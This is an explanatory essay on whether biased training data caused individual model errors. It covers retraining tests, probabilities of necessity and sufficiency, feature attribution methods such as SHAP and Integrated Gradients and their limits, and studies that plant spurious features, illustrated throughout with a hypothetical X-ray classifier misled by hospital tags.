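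The random choice of training examples can also change an individual prediction. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different random samples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. All 100 agreed about one person and split evenly over another. They define self-consistency as the probability that two such models agree about a case. With a more flexible type of model, nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency of about 0.5, the lowest possible value, so the predictions for those cases were effectively random.

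The same people in a dataset could have had different labels. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan may still default, and the dataset then records a default. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, study how much a person's prediction would vary if all the labels were drawn again. They train a model, use its probabilities to generate new labels, retrain on those, and repeat, because nobody can offer the same loans twice. The variation tends to be larger for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few others like them in the data.

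The original collection contains 700 untagged images with the sign, like patient A's, and 225 of them are from diseased patients. If each of the 700 had a 32% chance of being from a diseased patient, redrawing the labels would typically change that count by about 12, but a diseased majority would require at least 351. A collection of 100 images would contain only about seven like A's. About 16% of the time, at least four of those seven would be from diseased patients, and a model that followed the majority would then get A right by luck, despite the bias.

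Whether a retrained model would have avoided an error depends on which retrained model is meant. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the effect of changing the data as a change in that distribution. They found training examples whose removal hardly changed the average output but greatly changed how much it varied between runs. Blaming a single error on biased data then means claiming that the bias raised the probability of that output from one figure to another.

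*MAGIC* (2025) examines how one specific model would have behaved if trained on other data, rather than how a newly initialised one would. That seems closer to a patient's complaint, which is about the model the hospital actually used. But the answer may then depend on the random numbers used in a single training run. If the bias made an error much more likely, it would be odd to conclude that the bias played no part just because the same random numbers happen to reproduce the error on unbiased data.

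Measuring these probabilities directly takes a lot of computation. To find how leaving out each of 50 training examples affects a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models. For each of 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix all the random choices in a run, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with a different example missing from each. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of retraining instead of measuring it.

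### Was the bias necessary, and was it enough?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation has a measure that fits the retraining test. The probability of necessity, as *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) explains, is the chance that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both in fact occurred. Courts often deal with this kind of question. For a wrong output it is

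P(output right without the bias | data biased, output wrong)

Suppose 90 of 100 models trained on biased data get some patient wrong, compared with 30 of 100 trained on unbiased data. If each biased run is paired with an unbiased one, at least 60 of the 90 errors must disappear, because only 30 unbiased runs are wrong, and at most 70 can, because only 70 are right. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 60/90 (67%) and 70/90 (78%). It equals the lower bound if removing the bias never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove general results of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation*. Data often only put bounds on such a probability, and extra assumptions can narrow the bounds to a single value.

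Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would produce the event, given that both were absent. In the same example, 70 of the unbiased runs are right, and the bias would make between 60 and 70 of them wrong, so the probability of sufficiency is between 86% and 100%. The difference between necessity and sufficiency helps explain patient B's error. The bias was not necessary for the error, because the missing sign was enough to cause it. But the missing tag was enough too, since in A's case it outweighed even a visible sign. Testing only for necessity would therefore rule out the bias as a cause whenever a second cause would have produced the same error.

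*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) uses sufficiency to find the training labels behind a misclassification. In its example, a developer trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals, but a faulty script has labelled all five cars in the training set as animals. The classifier then misclassifies a new car as an animal. Correcting one of the five labels and retraining doesn't fix the error, because the other four labels still cause it. Correcting several helps, but the developer doesn't know which ones to correct, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every training image.

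Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election that A wins by 56 votes to 45. Everyone who voted for A contributed to the win, although no single vote decided it. One can measure a vote's contribution by how often it would decide the result across the possible combinations of other votes. By that measure, California, with 55 electoral votes, contributes more to a US presidential result than Wyoming, with three.

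To score training labels, the method generates many alternative labellings of the training set, most of them close to the real one, and works out the classifier each would produce. It keeps the labellings whose classifier gets the new car right. When one of these changes a particular image's label, the method restores the actual label and checks whether the error returns. The share of cases in which it returns is that label's probability of sufficiency, and the labels with the highest scores are the most suspect. A mislabelled car can score highly because some alternative labellings correct just enough of the other cars for this one to be decisive. Chakarov and colleagues' tool, Psi, approximates the retraining, since full retraining for every labelling would take far too long.

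Psi was tested on several datasets in which 10% of the labels had been corrupted. Some of the corruption was systematic. In a set of film reviews, for example, every review containing a certain word was marked as negative.

| Data and corruption | Share of Psi's suspects that were corrupted: logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, systematic | 58% | 100% |
| Census incomes, systematic | 70% | 100% |
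| Artificial data with well-separated classes, random | 93% | 38% |
| Artificial data with overlapping classes, random | 11% | 18% |

Picking labels at random would score about 10%. Psi did well on systematic errors, which are the kind that matter here. Chakarov and colleagues explain that random errors barely changed the classifier, so the method had little to trace.

Psi would not find the bias in the X-ray example, because every label there is correct and the bias comes from which images the collection contains. The lesson of the five cars still applies. Among untagged images with the sign, 475 are healthy and 225 diseased, so it would take 251 more diseased ones to change the majority. Adding all 251 to the original collection would correct A's result, but adding any one of them alone would not.

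### Which unbiased data?

The retraining test compares the real dataset with an imaginary unbiased one, but there is usually more than one way to imagine it. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, consider a company that sets salaries with a model trained on its current employees' pay. The unbiased dataset would have higher salaries for some women if women are said to have been underpaid by up to $10,000, or lower salaries for some men if men are said to have been overpaid. Both describe the same discrimination, but models trained on the two datasets can predict different salaries for the same new employee.

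Meyer and colleagues propose considering every plausible version of the data and reporting the range of predictions. In their illustration, a new employee whom the original model would pay $73,000 could get anything from $68,000 to $83,000. An error is clearly due to the bias if it disappears under every plausible correction, and not due to it if it disappears under none. If it disappears under only some, the answer depends on which correction one believes is right.

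There may be many cases in between. Meyer and colleagues worked out exact prediction ranges for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. On census data, if 1% of the training labels might be wrong, the predicted income class could change for 49.3% of the people tested. This is a worst case because the 1% can be whichever labels would most change each person's result. Restricting which labels could be wrong made the predictions more stable. When only the "low income" labels of Black people could be wrong, more than 95% of predictions stayed fixed. The figure was lower, but still above 60%, when only the "high income" labels of White people could be wrong. This difference is partly because fewer than 2% of the people in the data were Black.

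The same difficulty affects patient A, as the model's estimated chances of disease show.

| Training data | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 32% | 0.6% |
| New collection with an uninformative tag, half diseased | 90% | 10% |
| Original collection with all tags painted over | 90% | 10% |
| Original collection without the tagged images | 32% | 0.6% |
| New collection with an uninformative tag, 5% diseased | 32% | 0.6% |

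Deleting the tagged images gets rid of the tag but also removes most of the diseased patients. Only 5% of the remaining patients are diseased, which lowers A's odds exactly as much as the missing tag did before. The last row has the same effect for a different reason. If the disease is rare where the hospital will use the model, an unbiased collection should reflect that, and a visible sign is then not enough for a diagnosis. A's error is due to the bias only if about half the patients the model will be used on are diseased, or at least more than one in ten. We cannot tell from the images alone which comparison is right, for the reason behind "no fair lunch".

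### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

Some philosophers doubt that people can be held to account for every machine error, even when the error has a cause. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) define a strange error as one that results from changes to the input that people either miss or consider irrelevant, and whose output would seem radically wrong to people who knew the right answer. In a famous example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers had altered the image almost invisibly. Strange errors also happen without tampering. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions and diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis because of some obscure pattern in the scan.

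Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody may be to blame for some of the harms these errors cause. On most accounts, people are culpable for a harm only if they were aware of the risk or neglected to find out about it. But networks group things differently from people, so people cannot predict which wrong label will come up or which inputs will trigger it. Without a theory of such errors, the developers could not have found out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend compensation schemes that don't depend on finding a culprit.

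They limit the claim themselves. Testing can still find ordinary errors, and developers who test carelessly are culpable for them. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur should also allow for them. They also doubt that a mistake can be radical when the only possible answers are "diseased" and "healthy". If they are right, patient A's case is not a radical mistake.

Another reason A's error is a poor candidate is that developers know to look for things like the tag, even though people would consider it irrelevant to the diagnosis. Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* gives annotations at the edges of medical images as an example of a spurious feature that models learn to use.

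Legal liability requires less foresight than Rathkopf and Heinrichs' argument assumes. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes an American case in which someone cleaned a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The court still imposed liability because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame, even if the rat's role was not. By the same reasoning, a hospital needn't have foreseen that a corner tag would mislead the model about patient A. It is enough that models trained on images from a few hospitals are known to pick up differences between those hospitals.

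*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that chance in training doesn't remove responsibility either, but moves it from the single output to the decision to use a system that could produce that range of outputs, and to what the designers knew or should have known about the rare bad ones. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that developers can avoid blame by treating individual errors as inevitable "bugs". These are good objections to excusing errors in general, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the panda.

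*The strangest error*, a blog reply to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, goes further than they do and argues that no theory will ever predict strange errors. Such a theory would have to predict which patterns a model will wrongly generalise from, and this would require a justified general rule of induction, which philosophers have long failed to find. The argument may be right about predicting every error, but it is less convincing about particular kinds, since people learned to expect trouble from marks on X-rays without solving the problem of induction.

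Biased data can cause an error whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Developers can test whether the data caused an error after the harm is done by removing a suspected bias and retraining the model, and the result doesn't depend on what they expected beforehand. But after a strange error, they may not know which bias to remove.

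## What can scores on input features say about a wrong output?

Before developers can remove a bias and retrain the model, they need a suspected bias to test, and the obvious place to look for one is the input. Feature attribution methods score the parts of an input and need only the finished model, so a hospital could apply one to patient A's X-ray as soon as it discovered the error. Four methods published between 2013 and 2017 are still widely used.

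### How four methods compute their scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which scores pieces of the input that people can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME makes many copies of the input, removes a random selection of pieces from each by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each piece is treated as either present or absent, and its weight in the sum is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input. Patches also can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because every patch has the tint.

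Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. Suppose one starts out knowing nothing about a patient, so that the best guess at the model's output is its average over some reference group, and then fills in the patient's features one by one. Each feature moves the output by an amount that can depend on which features came before it. A feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders. With p features, the score of feature j is

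φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features without j, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the patient's values and the others come from the reference group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

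Gradients are much cheaper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how steeply the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly:

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I = I₀

where I₀ is the image and S_c(I) is the network's score for class c. The size of each entry in w becomes the brightness of that pixel on a "saliency map", and a single backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

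A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

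IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

A baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features, against which the method measures their contributions. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. The reference group in SHAP and the grey patches in LIME serve the same purpose. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method depends on choices like these and that researchers should report them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same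 prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who describe this case, admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

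### Exact scores for patients A and B

In the X-ray example, the model's log-odds of disease are ±2.94 for the tag plus ±2.20 for the sign (positive if present, negative if absent). Half the training images have the tag and half show the sign, so both contributions average zero when the training set is the reference group. Patient A's image shows the sign but has no tag, so the Shapley values are −2.94 for the tag and +2.20 for the sign, regardless of the order in which the features are filled in.

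| | Score of the tag | Score of the sign | Log-odds (before rounding of the parts) | Estimated chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | −2.94 | +2.20 | −0.75 | 32% |
| Patient B | −2.94 | −2.20 | −5.14 | 0.6% |

These scores are exact. The tag has the same score for both patients and is the largest push towards "healthy" in both cases. But if the tag is ignored, only the sign's score is left, so A's error disappears and B's remains, as happens after retraining on unbiased data. Anyone who looked only at the tag's score would blame the bias equally for both errors.

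A reader could get the right answer by subtracting the tag's score from the total. This works because the model is a simple sum and retraining happens to leave the sign's weight unchanged. But in a neural network, removing the tag may change how the network responds to the rest of the image, and a retrained network may rely on entirely different features.

The scores also don't depend on the correct answer. An untagged healthy patient whose X-ray shows the sign gets exactly the same scores as A, but for that patient "healthy" is right. Because right and wrong outputs can have the same attribution, a correct attribution of the output doesn't by itself explain the error. Explaining the error also requires knowing that A is ill and that the tag should not have counted.

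Another version of SHAP does give the tag different scores in the two cases. The calculation above fills in the unknown feature from the whole training set, while Lundberg and Lee's original definition uses only training images that match what is already known about the patient. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions are sure to agree only when the features are independent. The tag and the sign are not independent in the training set as a whole, where 86% of the tagged images show the sign and only 14% of the untagged ones do. Under the original definition, A's scores are −4.80 for the tag and +4.05 for the sign, and B's are −2.68 and −2.47. These scores also credit each feature for what it reveals about the other. For patient B, the tag still pushes the output towards "healthy" more than the sign does, even though removing the tag would not correct the error.

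The scores also don't show whether a feature is spurious or useful. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the answer but help a model use another feature. In the paper's example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may have to correct for age, and most popular attribution methods then give age a score. The same could happen with X-rays. If a patch of lung can look bright because of either disease or overexposure, a model can do better by subtracting the brightness of a blank strip at the edge of the film. A doctor who saw the strip highlighted on a heat map might mistake it for another hospital tag and have it cropped out, which would make the model worse. The scores would be faithful to the model, but the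 doctor would need to know how the images were made to interpret the scores.

### When the cause is something missing

In A's case, the absence of a tag pushed the model towards "healthy", and an absence is hard to show on a heat map. If the hospital uses Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and the corner where a tag would be is also black in A's X-ray, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every pixel in that corner. Those pixels therefore all score zero, however much the network relies on them. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this among the method's disadvantages.

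The effect of the baseline is easy to see in the example.

| Baseline | A: tag | A: sign | B: tag | B: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training images | −2.94 | +2.20 | −2.94 | −2.20 |
| An image with neither tag nor sign | 0 | +4.39 | 0 | 0 |
| An image with both tag and sign | −5.89 | 0 | −5.89 | −4.39 |

Each row correctly accounts for the difference between the patient's log-odds and the baseline's. With the second baseline, A's map would show only the disease sign, as evidence of disease, even though the model classified the X-ray as healthy. B's map would be blank. The third baseline is better suited to explaining why the model answered "healthy" rather than "diseased", because it compares each patient with a typical diseased one. It gives the missing tag a large score, but on a heat map that score would fall on an empty corner, and the viewer would have to guess what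 was missing.

This is less of a problem with tables because a table, unlike a picture, can have an entry for something that is absent. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, and the explanation lists "no fatigue", an entry in the table of symptoms, as evidence against the diagnosis.

Even when the relevant feature is present, a map shows only where it is. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. The model might have responded to the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it.

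### An impossibility theorem

The X-ray model is simple enough for exact scores to describe it fully. For more flexible models, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores of a common type may reveal nothing about how the model behaves near the input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

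Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A case with one feature shows why this causes trouble. Suppose a model's output depends only on age, and the patient is 60. By completeness, the score for age is the output at 60 minus the average output over the reference group. Suppose one model outputs 0.3 at every age from 55 to 65, while another model's output rises steeply over that range and equals 0.3 at 60. Both models can have an average output of 0.3, given suitable outputs for younger and older people. Age then scores zero in both, although only the second model's output is highly sensitive to small changes in age around 60, and the first model's output is constant there. Different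 outputs at distant ages could give both models any other score as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of hypothesis tests. A user has two hypotheses about how the output changes when one feature varies a little, for example "it stays the same" and "it rises". The user sees only the attribution scores and picks one. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

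specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% on both, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave as each hypothesis describes near the input and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition. The baseline must also include some values outside the range the user is asking about. Without further assumptions, nobody can then guarantee that these methods beat random guessing about the model's local behaviour. One of the paper's applications is whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they satisfy completeness and linearity. It does not show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

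The theorem does not rule out reliable scores in every case. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models, which is why the scores for A and B were reliable. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they always correctly measure sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a method might still do well on average over the models that training produces, if one can justify assumptions about those models.

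Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For one simple family of curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. However, the image tests treated every pixel as a separate feature, and a score for a single pixel may be much less reliable than one for a whole tag.

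Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion about tabular data with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than its output alone does. SHAP values are informative if the model is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not if the tree could be any depth. Gradients are informative if the model's output is known to change slowly and smoothly. A hospital might therefore learn more from an attribution if it also had some guarantee of how simple or stable the model is.

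Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many altered inputs. If there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change, n random queries will detect a sensitivity to one feature with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may vary and ε is the smallest change in the output that matters. The test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. A real tag covers far more than ten pixels, so in practice one would add or remove the whole tag at once, which takes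 a single query but requires knowing that the tag is what to test.

### Distortions that the methods add

The theorem applies even to perfectly computed scores. The methods that compute the scores can also introduce patterns of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six attribution methods on two language models, BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT. They trained the models on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and the top-scoring item should have been equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence.

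In sequences of full stops and commas, however, plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions, but gave them to full stops more often than to commas. On a scale from 0 (no preference for any position) to 1, gradients scored 0.66 and LIME 0.07. Some of these preferences may come from the models, since their starting weights can favour certain positions. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of the preferences must come from the methods.

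Kamp and colleagues then trained the models to distinguish real passages that describe causes from those that do not, which both models did almost perfectly. Every passage had three sentences, shown in all six possible orders so that no position was more informative than another. The methods' preferences were mostly weaker than before, but explanations of BERT still favoured the last sentence, especially in passages without causal statements. In those passages the methods also gave more of their top scores to punctuation and words like "the". This may be the language version of the missing tag, since the reason for the output was the absence of words like "because", and the methods had to give the top score to something in the passage.

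Another problem with methods that switch off parts of the input is that the altered inputs look unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still in plain view. Across many scans, blacking out patches pushed the predictions towards "healthy". LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from such predictions, so they may score a patch of normal tissue as supporting the "tumor" label merely because black squares push the prediction towards "healthy".

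Sridhar and colleagues correct for this with a small linear adjustment to the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs match those for intact ones. The adjustment reduced the skew on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model on masked inputs did, though not for the brain scans. It does not account for which part of an image is masked. It pulls the prediction back towards the original label even when the mask hides the tumour, so it can correct the general skew but not the error in any particular patch. The resulting explanation also describes the adjusted model, which differs slightly from the one that made the mistake.

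Explanations can also vary because the models themselves differ. In the electrocardiogram study, attribution maps for networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of just 0.52. *Signal or noise?* treats this as a weakness of the methods, on the principle that equivalent networks should get the same explanation. But Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed that principle, defined equivalent networks as those that give identical outputs for every input. The networks in the study were only similarly accurate, so they may have relied on different parts of the recording.

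Correlated features make such instability hard to avoid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, the order of two correlated features with equal effects flipped about half the time. Chance could therefore determine which feature a patient is told mattered more.

### Testing a named suspicion

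Defenders of attribution methods can accept much of this and still argue that the scores help check a specific suspicion. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Haufe and colleagues criticize attribution methods, but they also mention a case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used attribution while tracking down a watermark that an image classifier relied on.

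In the newsgroup case, LIME's score was only a reason to investigate. It became convincing because of the count in the training data and the common knowledge that message headers have no bearing on religion. Günther and colleagues similarly think that uninformative explanations may not matter much in debugging or exploring data, but do matter in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect an explanation to be reliable. A developer can follow up a misleading score with an experiment, but a patient who is given that score as the reason for a misdiagnosis usually cannot.

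One might object that anyone who already suspects the tag can simply edit the image and doesn't need attribution scores. For a single image this is right. But gradients take only one pass per image, so developers could use them to screen thousands of X-rays for high scores in the corner and then confirm the result by editing a few. They should look at X-rays that have a tag. There, the tag can show up on the map, for instance in the 250 healthy training patients whom the model wrongly calls diseased. On A's X-ray, a method with a black baseline would find nothing in the corner. (Whether attribution maps help people who have no suspicion to begin with is a separate question, which experiments with planted biases address.)

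Even if such a test succeeded, it would not show what caused the errors on A and B. If the developers paste a tag onto A's X-ray, the model's estimate rises from 32% to 99.4%, and if they paste one onto B's, it rises from 0.6% to 68%. Both outputs change to "diseased", which shows that the model relies on the tag in both cases, but a model trained without the bias would still get B wrong.

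## Do explanations expose a bias that nobody suspected?

Only a developer who already suspects that a model relies on hospital tags will think to test it by pasting one onto an X-ray. Other developers need an explanation to reveal the tag's influence. Whether explanations do this is hard to test on real models, because usually nobody knows what the model relied on. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the model may have used that corner, or the explanation method may have highlighted it for some other reason.

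### Planting a bias

Researchers can test explanations by planting a bias in the training data. They add a spurious feature to the examples of one class, train a model, and confirm that the model relies on the feature. They can then check whether an explanation points to this known cause.

The confirmation matters because a model may ignore a planted feature. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a "spurious score" to measure whether a model relies on the feature. Among images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to a chosen class, the score is the share that switch to that class when the feature is added. A model with a score above 0.85 counts as biased, and one that scores below 0.1 for every feature and class counts as normal. The model in the X-ray example would score 1, because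 pasting a tag onto any untagged image it labels "healthy" changes the output to "diseased". The model retrained with an uninformative tag would score 0.

The approach also works for sound and text. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network that recognises emotions in speech. Mixing coughs into the "happy" recordings raised its score for recognising happiness from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is chance. A good explanation of a "happy" output should then mark the moment of the cough. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds a microscope-lens artefact to varying proportions of one class of skin photographs, to test whether a method's results track how strongly a network relies on the artefact. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds distractors, such as a bright pixel or the word "peach", to a set of test cases, to test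 whether explanations wrongly attribute outputs to them.

Planted biases tend to be cleaner than natural ones, in that the feature looks much the same every time and often matches the label perfectly. A method that misses a planted bias will probably miss subtler natural ones too, but finding a planted bias is weaker evidence that the method would work in a hospital.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

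In their 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on sky and every dog on bamboo. This was a fairly easy case because the spurious background was easy to see. They tested 15 attribution methods on 190 pictures and measured structural similarity, which rates how alike two images look, from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones.

They compared each map with two versions of the right answer. The strict version assigned all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The looser version also accounted for how the method scored the same background without an animal. Against the looser version, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps did find the background. Against the strict version, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1, including VarGrad, which had the highest score against the looser version. Researchers who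 plant a bias know what caused an output, but they still have to decide what a correct map of that cause looks like.

The maps would give a developer little sign that a training label was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared two maps of the same picture, one from a network trained on its correct label and one from a network trained on the wrong label. The two maps were alike for every method, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99.

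They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
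| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Most people who saw maps of the background-reliant model said the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds.

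Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be specific to dogs. Many people can recognise a beagle, so they can judge the prediction without an explanation. A doctor consults a model about a patient partly because the right answer is not obvious, and so cannot judge the prediction in the same way.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The 2020 participants could see the background in every picture they examined. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when people don't know which feature to look for and may not have a picture that contains it. The main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers added one of three features to the images of children before puberty: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

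Three measures compare the resulting maps, again by structural similarity.

- The known-signal measure takes a biased model and images that contain the feature, and compares the maps with an ideal one that marks only the feature. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the feature and compares a biased model's maps with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because someone who saw only such images would notice nothing unusual.
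- The false-alarm measure takes images with the feature and makes the same comparison. A high value is again bad, because the maps then make a normal model look biased.

For the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) gave similar results. The fourth, guided backpropagation, is a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

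| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but hardly showed the blur. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm value. In the 2020 study, its maps barely changed when the researchers reset the upper layers of a network to random weights, so the maps can't reveal much about what those layers have learned.

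False alarms were common for the other methods too. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain-gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the methods the maps of biased and normal models did differ on images without a tag. They still conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, and this seems right. A hospital has only one model, so it has no unbiased model to compare it with, and an untagged image has no tag for the map to highlight. A difference between two models' maps would also be weak evidence of bias, since networks that differ only in their random seeds can produce quite different maps.

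Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, the concept score, measures how strongly an output depends on a property that the user defines with a set of example images. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. When someone tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist and fingers, the scores of biased and normal models did not differ significantly. However, concept scores raised fewer false alarms than the maps.

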